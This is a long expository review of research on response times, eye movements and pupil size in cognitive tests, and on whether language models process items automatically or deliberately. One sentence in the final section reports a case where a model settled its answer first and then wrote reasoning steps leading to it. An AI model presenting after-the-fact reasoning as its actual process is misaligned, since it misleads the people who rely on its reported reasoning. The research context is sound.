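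A test can also discourage guessing through its scoring rule. Math Garden, the practice program that Coomans and colleagues studied, gives children a score of

*S* = (2*x* − 1)(1 − *t*),

where *x* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *t* is the share of the 20 seconds that the child has used. A correct answer after 4 seconds earns 0.8 points, and a wrong one costs 0.8. A wrong answer after 18 seconds costs only 0.1. A child who has less than an even chance of being right therefore does better to press the question-mark button, which scores zero.

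### Fast answers do better on easy items

Across many tests, answers that come faster than expected are more often correct. According to De Boeck and Jeon, this relation is strongest on easy items, weakens as items get harder, and can reverse on the hardest. Researchers have found such a link between speed and accuracy, called local dependence, in children and adults, in school tests and intelligence tests, with and without answer options, and in both high-stakes and low-stakes testing. Rapid guessing cannot explain why fast answers to easy items are more often correct, because it would make fast answers less accurate.

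This does not contradict the fact that people do better when they have more time, because giving everyone extra time is different from comparing people who choose to take more or less of it. A person who uses an extra minute may be checking a good answer or may be stuck.

In some data the relation is also curved, with accuracy rising and then falling as residual time increases. De Boeck and Jeon report that the turning point comes earlier on tests that depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. A person who knows a fact can usually produce it soon, so a long delay suggests a wrong answer. On a reasoning item, a long delay may just mean that the solution has many steps.

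In *Conditional Dependence across Slow and Fast Item Responses*, Kim, Jeon and Partchev (2024) confirmed the general pattern of local dependence in tests of verbal analogies, pattern matrices and chess, but found that it differed between people. A result that holds on average may therefore not describe how a particular person handled an item.

*The Value of Individual Screen Response Time in Predicting Student Test Performance* (Tan and Bulut, 2025) used data from 13,829 fourth graders who took the 2019 mathematics tasks of TIMSS, an international comparative study of school pupils. The computer recorded the time spent on each screen, which held one or more related questions. Longer times went with higher test scores on some screens and lower scores on others. Most of the predictive value came from how a child's time varied across screens, and much less came from the child's average time.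 These results relate times to total scores, so they do not measure local dependence directly, but they are a strong argument against judging a child's approach from the total time.

### Two classes of answers

One way to study local dependence is to sort answers into a fast class and a slow class and ask whether the same items are difficult in both. Partchev and De Boeck (2012), in *Can fast and slow intelligence be differentiated?*, did this with a matrix test and a verbal analogies test. Their model has two stages. An answer is first either fast or slow, and then either right or wrong, with separate abilities and item difficulties for the two speeds:

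ln(*P*(correct | fast) / *P*(wrong | fast)) = *θ*₁ − *b*₁

ln(*P*(correct | slow) / *P*(wrong | slow)) = *θ*₂ − *b*₂

If people use the same process for fast and slow answers, the difficulties *b*₁ and *b*₂ should follow the same pattern across items. The patterns differed, so Partchev and De Boeck concluded that the processes are different and that the two abilities can be distinguished. Coomans and colleagues note, however, that the abilities were rather strongly correlated.

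Later studies found much the same combination. De Boeck and Jeon report that items tend to be easier in the fast class, while the abilities in the two classes are identical or highly correlated. The work they draw on includes a 2016 study by DiTrapani and colleagues.

Coomans and colleagues tested whether the difference in ability or the difference in item difficulty matters more between fast and slow answers. They analyzed pairs of items from the 30 most played in each of four kinds of arithmetic. Each answer could be fast or slow and right or wrong, so a pair had 16 possible results. The hierarchical type of model, with no local dependence, clearly failed to fit 96% of the multiplication pairs and 60% of the subtraction pairs. A model with one ability but separate difficulties for fast and slow answers failed to fit 1% or fewer of the pairs in every kind of arithmetic. A model with separate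 abilities but one set of difficulties failed to fit between 9% and 31%.

The near-perfect fit is only weak evidence for the successful model, which had 14 adjustable parameters to describe 16 frequencies with a fixed total. But the model with separate abilities also had 14 parameters, so the comparison between the two is fair, and it supports a difference in the items over a difference in the abilities.

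Different difficulties suggest that people do different things when they answer fast and slowly, while a single ability suggests that they do the same thing. Both results can hold if there are two processes and the same people are good at both. A pupil who has practiced a lot of multiplication will recall more products and also calculate better, so tests of recall and of calculation could rank pupils in nearly the same order. Because a single process would also produce one ranking, the evidence for two processes has to come from the difficulties of the items.

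Molenaar and de Boeck's model uses an answer's residual time to estimate how likely it is to belong to the fast class, rather than splitting the times at a fixed point. On the Dutch exam, the dividing line fell 0.7 standard deviations below the expected time, and 79% of answers belonged to the slow class, so "slow" here includes answers given at an ordinary pace. The student who took 12 seconds was 0.86 standard deviations faster than expected, so that answer is about 72% likely to belong to the fast class. That raises the chance that it is correct from 86% to about 94%.

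For a student of average ability, their estimates imply these chances of answering the easy and the hard item from before correctly:

| Item | Without classes | Fast class | Slow class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 81% | 97% | 75% |
| Hard | 22% | 1% | 27% |

Of the exam's 20 items, four were almost certainly easier in the fast class and ten were almost certainly harder. Items on this exam, many of which students found difficult, were therefore not generally easier when answered fast. Success also depended more on ability in the fast class than in the slow one.

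Molenaar and de Boeck built a single ability into their model, so their results cannot show whether there are one or two abilities. They also treat the classes mainly as a statistical tool. If difficulty changed gradually with response time, a model with two classes would still capture most of the change. To show that there really are two components, researchers would need a stricter test, such as checking whether response time distributions that mix them in different proportions all cross at the same point.

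### The case for automatic and controlled processing

Goldhammer and colleagues explain the pattern by how much of a task has become automatic through practice. Practice can make a task automatic only when the rules and the order of the steps stay the same. On such tasks, a fast answer is a sign of skill. When each problem needs a new plan, people have to control the steps, and those who take more time do better.

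They tested this with 1,020 people aged 16 to 65 in Germany, who took part in a trial of PIAAC, an international survey of adult skills. There was no overall time limit. In one reading task, people had to search a preschool's list of rules for the latest time children should arrive. In one problem-solving task, they had to go through simulated search results and bookmark every job site that didn't require registration or a fee.

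People who took longer were less likely to be right on reading tasks, especially easy ones, but more likely to be right on problem-solving tasks, especially hard ones. As Goldhammer and colleagues had predicted, taking longer was a worse sign for skilled readers than for unskilled ones, and it helped skilled problem solvers less than unskilled ones. Someone who can already read fluently and use a browser has less to gain from extra time.

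The theory predicted all of these differences in advance, but other things could also produce them. The study's measure of time reflects a person's general pace as well as what they did on a particular task. And someone who gives up on the job search after two sites will be fast and wrong, however they were thinking.

Matrix puzzles are harder to reconcile with the theory. They should require controlled processing, yet most studies have found that faster answers are more often correct. Goldhammer and two colleagues later suggested that people who cannot find the solution spend extra time going over the answer options. If so, a long response time can be a sign of failure even on a task that requires controlled processing.

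### How one process could produce the same pattern

Attention gives a simpler explanation. People become slower and less accurate when their attention lapses, so fast answers to easy items will more often be right. On a hard item, the answer that comes to mind most readily may be wrong, and an attentive person may then reach it sooner. De Boeck and Jeon also point out that people probably guess more on hard items, which adds fast wrong answers. Together, attention and guessing could account for the reversal without any switch from automatic to controlled processing.

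The diffusion model makes the idea of a single process precise. It describes a choice between two answers as the gradual accumulation of noisy evidence until the total reaches one of two boundaries. The drift rate *v* is the average speed at which evidence builds up for the correct answer. The distance *a* between the boundaries represents caution. A further parameter covers the time for reading the question and giving the answer. If the process starts halfway between the boundaries and the noise has a standard size, then

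*P*(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*av*))

average decision time = (*a* / 2*v*) tanh(*av* / 2).

With *a* = 2 and *v* = 1, accuracy is 88% and the average decision time is 0.76 units. Halving the drift rate *v*, as a lapse of attention would, lowers accuracy to 73% and lengthens the time to 0.92. Raising *a* to 3 while keeping *v* at 1 raises accuracy to 95% and lengthens the time to 1.36. Slower answers can therefore be less accurate, if the evidence is weaker, or more accurate, if caution is greater.

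In this simple version, right and wrong answers take the same time on average if the parameters stay fixed. The model therefore produces local dependence only if drift or caution varies from item to item within a person. Real data can require changes in more than one parameter. Mulder and van Maanen (2013), in *Are Accuracy and Reaction Time Affected via Different Processes?*, found that faster accumulation of evidence partly explained how a cue improved people's judgments of touch, but they also needed a change in the time spent outside the decision to explain the effect.

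De Boeck and Jeon doubt that a single accumulation process can explain how people answer test items. Researchers developed the model for simple, very quick choices, but solving an analogy or a matrix puzzle probably takes several stages, and each might need its own accumulation process.

Lyu and Bolt (2024), in *A Psychometric Perspective on the Associations between Response Accuracy and Response Time*, offer a single-process account that does not depend on the details of the diffusion model. A person may know more or less about a particular item than their general ability suggests. For example, a mediocre mathematics student may know that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees when a better student does not. Lyu and Bolt add this item-specific knowledge, *η*, to general ability, *θ*, so that success depends on *θ* + *η* − *b*, where *b* is the item's difficulty.

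They then assume that people take longest when their chance of success is about 50%. People who know the answer can give it at once and people who have no idea move on, so only those in between have a reason to keep trying. In data from 5,929 people who took a 75-item college placement test in mathematics, times were longest when the person's ability and the item's difficulty were about equal.

For a person of average ability (*θ* = 0), the assumptions in their simulation give these results, with time in arbitrary units:

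| Item | Knows more than expected (*η* = 1) | Knows less than expected (*η* = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (*b* = −1) | 91% correct, time 0.59 | 50% correct, time 1.00 |
| Hard (*b* = 1) | 50% correct, time 1.00 | 9% correct, time 0.59 |

Fast answers are more often correct on the easy item and slow answers on the hard one, although everyone solves both items in the same way. Lyu and Bolt simulated 10,000 people and 200 items with these rules and sorted the answers into a fast class and a slow class. Item difficulty appeared to differ between the classes, with the same reversal that Molenaar and de Boeck had found, and success appeared to depend more on ability in the fast class. The simulation also reproduced the curved relation between time and accuracy.

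This removes much of the support that the class models seemed to give to two kinds of processing, but it does not show that there is only one. Lyu and Bolt accept that their account and real differences in processing could both be true, and they see no way to prove from the data which account is right. Knowing more about an item could also be what allows a person to answer it automatically. Still, local dependence is not enough to establish a second process, even when it reverses on hard items.

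### What the wrong answers add

Wrong answers contain information that a score of right or wrong leaves out. Coomans and colleagues compared the fast and slow errors that children in Math Garden made on 100 × 3000 and 80 × 2. These are some of the common ones, as shares of all errors at that speed:

| Problem | Wrong answer | Share of fast errors | Share of slow errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 3000 | 30,000 | 48% | 34% |
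| 100 × 3000 | 400,000 | 2% | 6% |
| 80 × 2 | 40 | 6% | 2% |
| 80 × 2 | 600 | 3% | 6% |

The differences are far too large to be due to chance. De Boeck and Jeon interpret the fast errors as slips or as the result of using a related operation instead. A child who answers 30,000 has left out a zero, and one who answers 40 has divided 80 by 2. They attribute the slow errors to complicated wrong procedures or slow guesses. For example, a child could get 400,000 by adding 1 and 3 and attaching all five zeros.

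This is better evidence about process than a difference in accuracy, because it concerns what the children may have done. But it covers only two problems, and the most common error on 100 × 3000 was the same at both speeds. Each child also gave only one answer to each problem, so the fast and slow errors on a problem came from different children. The children who answered slowly may have understood multiplication less well, in which case the errors would reflect differences in knowledge rather than a switch between two ways of thinking.

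### Timing the steps

Another approach is to start from a theory of the steps and test whether the times fit it. Robert Sternberg did this with analogies in the 1970s. Take "son is to aunt as daughter is to …", where the answer is "uncle". In Sternberg's theory, a person first encodes the three words. They then work out how "son" differs from "aunt" (in sex and generation), how "son" differs from "daughter" (in sex), and finally which word differs from "daughter" in the same two ways as "aunt" does from "son". If each word and each difference takes a certain amount of time, then

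*T* = constant + 3*a* + 2*b* + *c* + 2*d* + error,

where *a* is the time to encode a word and *b*, *c* and *d* are the times per difference in the three comparisons.

Sternberg could also show the first two words before starting the clock. The person then has only one word left to encode and has already compared "son" with "aunt", so the expected time falls by 2*a* + 2*b*. By varying the number of differences across many items, Sternberg estimated how long each step took each person.

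De Boeck and Jeon are surprised that researchers do not use this method more on cognitive tests. It yields much more specific claims than a division into fast and slow, and researchers could disprove those claims using response times. But it requires a theory of the steps in advance and assumes that people carry them out one after another. Researchers would need a different equation for a person who remembers the answer to an analogy or tries each option in turn.

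## What eye movements show about how a test item was solved

Response time measures only the total time a person spends on an item. An eye tracker, a camera that records where a person is looking, shows how they divide that time among the parts of the item. Psychologists who study reasoning tests have used eye trackers mostly with matrix puzzles.

A matrix puzzle is a 3 × 3 grid of figures with an empty cell at the bottom right. The test-taker chooses the missing figure from a set of options, usually eight. Suppose the top row shows one, two and three circles, the middle row shows one, two and three squares, and the bottom row shows one triangle, two triangles and the empty cell. The number rises from left to right and the shape changes from row to row, so the answer is three triangles. The wrong options might include two triangles, four triangles and three squares.

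### Constructive matching and response elimination

In the 1970s, the psychologist Richard Snow recorded people's eye movements during ability tests that included matrix puzzles, then asked them how they had approached the problems (von Gugelberg, 2026, *Individual Differences in Problem-Solving Behavior in Reasoning Tests*). High scorers tended to report working out the missing figure before looking for it among the options, and they spent most of the time looking at the grid. Snow later named this strategy constructive matching. Low scorers more often looked back and forth between the grid and the options, which Snow called response elimination. Some people used one strategy throughout, while others switched when their first approach failed.

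In 2006, Vigneau, Caissie and Bors turned these descriptions into measurements. They gave 55 people 14 puzzles from Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a widely used and fairly hard test, and found the same link between constructive matching and high scores.

People can also combine the two. In the mixed strategy that Jarosz, Raden and Wiley described in 2019, a person finds one rule, discards the options that break it, and returns to the grid for the next rule. In the example, someone might notice the number of figures first, drop every option that doesn't have three, and then think about shape.

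### What researchers measure

The basic unit is the fixation, a brief pause of the eye on one spot. From the sequence of fixations, researchers calculate:

- **Share of time on the grid:** the time the eyes spend on the grid, divided by the total time on the item. Some studies divide by the time on the grid and options only, which leaves out blank parts of the screen.
- **Time before the first look at the options:** either in seconds or as a share of the total time.
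- **Number of switches:** how many times the eyes move from the grid to the options or back.
- **Switch rate:** the number of switches divided by the time on the item.
- **Row and column scans:** three fixations in succession that cover all three cells of a row or a column.

Suppose Ana and Ben both solve the example in 12 seconds. The cells are numbered 1 to 9, from left to right and top to bottom. Ana spends nine seconds on the grid, looking at cells 1 through 8 in order and then at 2, 5 and 8. She then takes three seconds to find three triangles among the options.

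Ben looks at cells 7 and 8 for two seconds and then at the option with three squares for one second. He checks cell 6 for a second, sees that it has three squares, and rejects that option. He then spends two seconds on the options with two and four triangles and two seconds on cells 3 and 6. Both cells have three figures, so he rejects those options too. He looks at the option with three triangles for one second, checks cell 8 for another, and takes two seconds to return to the options and choose.

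| Measure | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time on the grid | 9/12 = 75% | 6/12 = 50% |
| Time before first look at options | 9 s (75% of total) | 2 s (17% of total) |
| Number of switches | 1 | 7 |
| Switch rate | 0.08 per second | 0.58 per second |
| Scans | Rows and a column | None |

Most people fall between Ana and Ben. Laurence, Mecca and colleagues (2018), in *Eye Movements and Cognitive Strategy in a Fluid Intelligence Test*, tested 34 students on 18 puzzles. On average, the students spent 40 seconds on a puzzle, first looked at the options after 11 seconds, and switched between the puzzle and the options 10.6 times. Even the student who switched least averaged 3.4 switches per puzzle, so nobody worked like Ana throughout.

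### How well gaze predicts scores

Niebaum and Munakata (2023), in *The Development of Relational Reasoning*, gave 24 of Raven's advanced puzzles to 51 adults, and von Gugelberg tested 300 people on a similar test. The correlations with test scores, including those of Vigneau and colleagues, were:

| Study | People | Share of time on grid | Seconds before first look | Number of switches | Switch rate |
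|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigneau and colleagues | 55 | .48 | .41 | −.27 | −.43 |
| Laurence and colleagues | 34 | .26 | .55 | .10 | −.68 |
| Niebaum and Munakata | 46 (without outliers) | .48 | .49 | .18 | −.56 |
| von Gugelberg | 300 | .23 | .26 | −.28 | −.44 |

All four studies link higher scores to more time on the grid, a later first look and a lower switch rate, although the .26 for Laurence and colleagues could be due to chance. The largest study found weaker relations than most of the small ones. In that study, differences in switch rate account for about 19% of the differences in scores, compared with 46% in the smallest study.

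The number of switches is a poor predictor of scores because people who spend longer on a puzzle have more opportunities to switch. Dividing by time corrects for this, but if people who take longer also score higher, the switch rate could predict scores just because time is in the denominator. Time does not seem to be the main explanation, however. The correlations that Laurence and colleagues report imply that, among people who took equally long, switch rate would still correlate with the score at about −.53. The figure for von Gugelberg's data is about −.42.

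Scanning along rows and columns is a more direct sign that someone is looking for the rules. In Niebaum and Munakata's study, adults scanned at least one row or column on 78% of the puzzles, and those who did so more often scored higher (a correlation of .41). The correlation was .63 for 6-year-olds and a less certain .26 for 9-year-olds, who solved a different set of puzzles. Hannon (2025), in *Sources of Individual Differences in Children's Matrix Problem-Solving Abilities*, also found that, among 67 children aged 7 and 8, the better solvers scanned rows and columns more.

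Other gaze measures have been less consistent. Vigneau and colleagues found that the best predictor of scores was how evenly people divided their time between the four cells at the top left and the rest of the grid, but Laurence and colleagues found no reliable relation between this measure and scores.

Gaze on one test may also predict performance on another. Laurence, Jana and colleagues (2023), in *Eye Gaze Patterns during Reasoning Provide Insights Regarding Individual Differences*, used gaze on matrix puzzles to predict scores on a test in which people continue a sequence of dominoes by drawing the missing dots. That test has no answer options to eliminate, so a successful prediction would suggest that gaze reflects more than skill at multiple choice. Their statistical model explained 57% of the variance in domino scores, but they fitted it to 50 students and checked it on only 10, too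 few for a precise estimate.

None of these correlations shows that looking at the grid for longer makes people solve more puzzles. A person who can't find the rules has no figure to look for and may turn to the options for help. One eye-tracking experiment found that teaching people the rules made them look at the options less, so knowing what to do can change where people look. *Taking another look at intelligence and personality using an eye-tracking approach* (Bardach, Schumacher and colleagues, 2024) cites a study that attributed about a third of the variance in people's score gains on Raven's puzzles to changes in their eye movements. Some of those people may have learned a better way to take the test without becoming better at reasoning in general.

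### Harder puzzles and later puzzles

Constructive matching requires a person to keep several rules in mind while building the missing figure, so people might give it up when a puzzle has too many. Gonthier and Roulin found such a shift in 2020 when they asked people which strategy they had used. The results of eye-tracking studies are more complicated.

Niebaum and Munakata arranged their puzzles in three rounds, each increasing in difficulty, so that the hard puzzles did not all come at the end. On harder puzzles, adults switched more in total but less often per second. They were also more likely to scan both a row and a column, and they waited longer before looking at the options. The extra scanning suggests more constructive matching and the extra switches suggest more response elimination, so people probably did more of both.

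Many tests get harder as they go on, so it is difficult to separate the effect of difficulty from that of practice or fatigue. In *Individual Differences in Strategy and the Item-Position Effect in Reasoning Ability Measures*, von Gugelberg and Troche (2025) gave 210 people Raven's 36 advanced puzzles in their usual order, and based their main results on the 164 who finished within the time limit. Over the test, the switch rate fell slightly and the share of time on the grid rose slightly, both signs of more constructive matching. But people also first looked at the options after a smaller share of the total time, which is a sign of less constructive matching.

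Von Gugelberg's 2026 study used a test in which difficulty went up and down, and estimated the effects of difficulty and position separately. On an average puzzle, people spent about 52% of the time on the grid and first looked at the options 41% of the way through. The estimated changes were small:

| Change | Share of time on grid | First look, as share of total time | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
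| Puzzle harder by one standard deviation | up 1.0 point | down 3.6 points | down 10% |
| Puzzle ten places later | down 0.6 points | up 1.7 points | no clear change |
| Person abler by one standard deviation | up 1.9 points | up 2.7 points | down 10% |

The earlier first look on hard puzzles may seem to contradict Niebaum and Munakata only because they measured it in seconds rather than as a share of total time. For example, if a person first looks at the options 10 seconds into an easy 20-second puzzle and 14 seconds into a hard 40-second puzzle, the first look comes later in seconds but falls from 50% to 35% of the total time.

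In von Gugelberg's study, more able people changed their switching and their time on the grid more as puzzle difficulty changed. People also differed more in how their gaze changed over the course of the test than in how it changed with difficulty. Some may have been learning the rules that recur across puzzles, but the study did not test this directly.

### Two kinds of work

Constructive matching and response elimination both involve controlled steps, so response elimination is not automatic, and looking at the options only once does not show that Ana succeeded fluently. Ana has to find two rules, remember them and combine them into a figure she has not seen. Ben has to compare each option with the grid and remember which ones he has rejected. Constructive matching probably demands more working memory, since Ben can look again at whatever he forgets, but response elimination also demands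 some.

The evidence on working memory fits a difference in amount. In von Gugelberg's study, people who were better at remembering sequences of squares on a screen had somewhat lower switch rates (r = −.24). When the analysis controlled for reasoning ability, memory had no clear overall effect on any of the three gaze measures.

Some easy puzzles form a pattern that people can complete almost at a glance. Someone who solves one automatically might look at the grid, switch once to the answer options and choose, just as Ana does, only faster. Eye movements are therefore better for telling how someone worked out an answer than for telling whether they had to work it out at all.

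It may not even divide people's work into two distinct kinds. Kucharský, Visser and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive strategies revealed by clustering eye movement transitions*, reanalyzed the recordings from the 34 students tested by Laurence and colleagues. For each of the 612 attempts at a puzzle, they calculated how likely the eyes were to move from each cell to every other cell or to the options. Software sorted the attempts into groups with similar movements, without any information about strategies or scores. In one group, people's eyes moved mostly along rows, while in the other they moved along both rows and columns. Neither group looked clearly like response elimination, and the two hardly differed in switching.

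Switch rate had correlated −.68 with the score in these same recordings, so a gaze measure can predict success well even if people's strategies differ only by degree.

Bardach and colleagues had a similar difficulty with 182 adults who took the CFT 20-R, a timed intelligence test. They planned to label examples of the two strategies by hand, but couldn't find enough clear ones. They suggest that the time limit may have made the strategies less distinct, although they didn't test people without a limit. Instead of labeling by hand, they used software to compare whole sequences of looks, and predicted each person's score from those of people with similar sequences. The predictions explained 35.9% of the variance in scores. Sequences that resembled constructive matching were usually more successful, but many sequences fell between the two strategies.

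### Errors and distractions

A single gaze measure can be unreliable, meaning that it ranks people inconsistently from one puzzle to another. On a scale where 1 is perfect, reliability for Niebaum and Munakata's adults was .89 for the time before the first look, .69 for the switch rate and only .41 for the share of time on the grid. Von Gugelberg and Troche found values of .94 to .97 for similar measures.

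Their longer test explains little of the gap, since by a standard formula, going from 24 puzzles to 36 would raise a reliability of .41 only to about .51. Equipment may matter more. Niebaum and Munakata's tracker recorded 50 times a second and missed about a quarter of the adults' viewing time, while the other tracker recorded 500 times a second with the head held still. Even with the better equipment, reliability was lower for changes over the test, at .40 for changes in switch rate. Eye movements are therefore a better guide to how a person generally works than to when they change strategy.

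Eye movements also depend on how a puzzle is drawn. De Winter, Dodou and Eisma (2023), in *Responses to Raven matrices*, gave 159 engineering students seven minutes for 12 puzzles. They measured visual complexity as edge density, the share of an image's pixels where the brightness changes sharply. A puzzle's edge density correlated with the number of fixations on the grid (.80) and with the time taken to answer (.83). The correlation with time was almost as strong after they controlled for the puzzle's place in the test, which they used as a proxy for difficulty. People also looked at the central cell about 60% more often than at the cells on the edge, perhaps because it is the easiest to reach from the others.

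The study used only twelve puzzles, and the students were in a hurry. De Winter and colleagues also applied their measure to 15 other studies and found a positive relation between edge density and response time in 14 of them, though it was usually weaker. Still, a large number of fixations may mean that the figures take longer to see, even if the rules are simple.

Visual complexity is mainly a problem when comparing different puzzles. If hard puzzles also have busier drawings, people may spend more time on the grid without changing their strategy. Ana and Ben saw the same drawings, so visual complexity can't explain the difference between them.

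### Pupil size as a sign of effort

Eye trackers also measure the pupil, which widens slightly when people think hard. Daniel Kahneman suggested watching this in a mirror while working out 81 × 17. In 1966, Kahneman and Jackson Beatty showed that the pupil widens more as people hold more digits in memory. *Pupil dilation as an index of effort in cognitive control tasks* (van der Wel and van Steenbergen, 2018) reviewed later research and found the same pattern on many tasks. But when there are too many digits to remember, the pupil stops widening and can even shrink.

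Pupil size could therefore help distinguish fluent from labored success, but a wider pupil might reflect either the task's demands or the person's effort. The distinction matters when comparing people of different ability. Ahern and Beatty found that more intelligent people did better at mental arithmetic while their pupils widened less. Van der Meer and colleagues found that people with higher reasoning scores solved analogies faster and more accurately, but their pupils widened more. According to *A closer look at cognitive control*, these people's pupils widened as much as other people's on a simple task and more on a difficult one.

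Van der Wel and van Steenbergen suggest that practice explains the conflict. Able people can do arithmetic with less effort because it is familiar, but they may put more effort into an analogy because it is new. On this account, a correct answer with little pupil widening could show efficiency on a familiar item, while an able person's correct answer to an unfamiliar item might be labored.

More recent evidence also links wider pupils to better performance on a demanding task. *Modulation of fronto-parietal and autonomic activity underpins preserved working memory* (2026) compared middle-aged and young adults who had to remember, after a delay, what they had seen. The weaker middle-aged performers' pupils widened less than young adults' pupils throughout the delay, while the stronger performers' pupils widened less only at the start.

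People's reports of effort do not always match how much their pupils widen. In *Impact of Background Noise and Sentence Complexity on Processing Demands*, the pupils of listeners with better working memory widened more while they followed speech, but these listeners described the task as less effortful. Their success was more labored than other people's if judged by pupil widening, but more fluent if judged by their reports.

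All of these results concern changes in pupil size during a task. By contrast, Lorente, Ruuskanen and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for association between pupil size and fluid intelligence*, tested 96 children and 95 parents and found almost no correlation between pupil size at rest and matrix scores (.08 and −.01). Pupils also respond to light, so even changes during a task are hard to interpret unless the items are about equally bright. Partly for this reason, De Winter and colleagues drew their puzzles in dark gray on a gray background.

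### The order of the steps

Ana and Ben both answered correctly in 12 seconds. If a response-time model predicted 12 seconds for each, both would have a residual time of zero, and their times would not reveal that they had worked differently. Their eye movements show that Ana examined the whole grid before she looked at any option, while Ben began to test options after two seconds.

Knowing the order lets researchers test a theory of the steps. If Ana works out the answer before she looks at the options, they can't have suggested it, and covering them for the first nine seconds should make no difference to her but should slow Ben down. Adding more wrong options should also slow Ben down more than Ana, because he checks them against the grid.

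Sternberg had to infer the steps in solving analogies from differences in total time across many items. An eye tracker can record some of the steps on a single item, and language models have no direct counterpart to this kind of evidence. But the tracker misses any step that doesn't require an eye movement. When Ana combines "three" and "triangle" in her head, her eyes may stay on cell 8, and the recording would look the same if she were daydreaming.

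## What automatic, heuristic and deliberate can mean for a language model

Researchers can observe a language model in much more detail than an eye tracker allows with a person. They can read the reasoning trace, if there is one, and with some models record every activation. But to sort a model's answers into automatic and deliberate ones, they first have to decide what those words mean for a neural network. Psychologists define them by working memory and intention, and it isn't obvious that a network has either.

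### Three translations

Many researchers call a model's answer automatic if it comes at once and deliberate if the model writes out steps first. Others call an answer automatic if it is settled in an early layer of the network and deliberate if it is settled only in the later layers. Still others ask whether the answer came from a heuristic, which fails on some class of items, or from a general procedure that works on all of them.

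The choice among these translations matters because they don't always agree. For example, a model can give an immediate answer by a sound general procedure. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a network to add whole numbers without writing any intermediate steps. They worked out how it did so, checked the method against rare as well as typical cases, and knew of no sum on which it would fail.

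A general-purpose model can also take several steps before it writes anything. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They found signs that the model gets to "Austin" in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, and signs that it had also memorized a similar sentence. When they replaced the activity that represented Texas with activity that represented California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the step through Texas affected the answer.

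Conversely, a long trace can follow a shortcut. Suppose a problem asks for the greatest number of regions inside a circle when straight lines join every pair of 5 points on its edge. A model might carefully count the regions for 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, get 1, 2, 4 and 8, and conclude that the number doubles each time. Its answer of 16 is correct, but for 6 points the same reasoning gives 32, and the true number is 31. A model can also fix its answer first and then produce steps that lead to it, as Anthropic found Claude's network had done in one mathematical example.

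The layer at which an answer appears doesn't show which method produced it either, since an answer that appears late can still come from shortcuts. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that the answer to a sum became readable only about halfway through a network, where a collection of narrow heuristics produced it.

### One operation for every token

There is an argument that a language model can have only one kind of processing, whatever it writes. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, describe the reasoning behind it before they qualify it. Because each word comes from a single one-way pass through the layers, such models seem on the surface to be purely automatic thinkers. The argument needs three premises:

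1. Every token comes from the same operation, a forward pass.
2. A forward pass is automatic.
3. A process made up only of automatic operations is itself automatic.

If all of these are true, a model that writes a thousand tokens before it answers has only done something automatic a thousand times.

A language model can compute different things on different inputs, even though every token goes through the same layers with the same connections. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the neurons (single units of the network) most important for each arithmetic operation were important only for that operation. Human thinking also runs on one brain made of similar cells, and dual-process theorists don't take that as evidence against their theories.

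A forward pass is automatic in the sense that it runs to the end once it starts, but it is less clear whether it does so without working memory. Given "(4 + 5) * 3 ==", Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly continues with 27. Lindsey and colleagues found that the activity representing 4 + 5 pushed the model toward writing "9", but also passed the 9 on to later parts of the network when the context showed that a multiplication was still to come. The calculating pupil does much the same with 340. However, the network can keep such a result only through its remaining layers, while the pupil can keep it for several seconds and use it in many ways.

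The same study found a form of planning. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the network represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings before the model began the second line. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. These cases show that a forward pass can hold and use intermediate results, but not how often it does.

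The premise that automatic parts can only make an automatic whole is the weakest of the three. The pupil doing the calculation recalls 7 × 3 automatically, but the calculation as a whole isn't automatic. Hagendorff and colleagues argue similarly that the text a language model has written can serve as its short-term memory, like a notepad that a person uses to solve a problem.

If the text works as a notepad, a model should do better when it has one. GPT-3-davinci-003, an older model, normally answered lure items in a few words. When Hagendorff and colleagues added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to the items, it wrote out steps every time. Correct answers rose from 5% to 28% and tempting wrong answers fell from 80% to 29%, but other wrong answers rose from 15% to 43% because the algebra was often bad. The written steps changed how the model reached its answers, even when they didn't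 help.

A model's written reasoning differs from human working memory because the text doesn't fade and the model can write a great deal of it. A model that reads back a number it wrote earlier, such as 340, may be closer to a pupil using scratch paper than to one calculating in their head.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, accept that there is only one operation and extend the idea to people. In their theory, people think by completing patterns, much as a language model does. "10 cents" is a short completion of the bat-and-ball problem, and "5 cents" usually comes at the end of a longer completion that sets up two equations. A memory load keeps interrupting the longer one. People sense a conflict when several completions are about equally likely, which is close to De Neys's idea of uncertainty. Deliberation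 is a habit they have learned for resolving that conflict. With practice, even a series of logical steps can become automatic.

The argument from a single operation doesn't show that models lack deliberate processing, because deliberation may depend on how the operations combine. But rejecting the argument doesn't show that there are two kinds of processing either. On Leibo and colleagues' theory, fast and slow thinking differ only in the length of the chain, in people as well as in models.

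### Lure items in older models

Whatever the right translation is, researchers can test whether a model's correct answers come from shortcuts by changing the items. Hagendorff and colleagues wrote 50 new versions of each of the three items in the Cognitive Reflection Test, so that models could not simply repeat a published solution. They gave them to people and to ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4:

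| Respondent | Correct | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

Even older and smaller models mostly gave nonsensical answers. The tempting errors appeared as models became able to interpret the question, then largely disappeared in the chat models.

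The chat models wrote out steps for most items, which might have explained their success. Hagendorff and colleagues therefore told them to give the shortest possible answer and not to explain it. ChatGPT-3.5 did about as well as before. ChatGPT-4's accuracy fell from 95% to 88%, and its tempting errors rose from 0% to 10%. By 2023, then, a model could succeed fluently, answering most lure items correctly without written steps.

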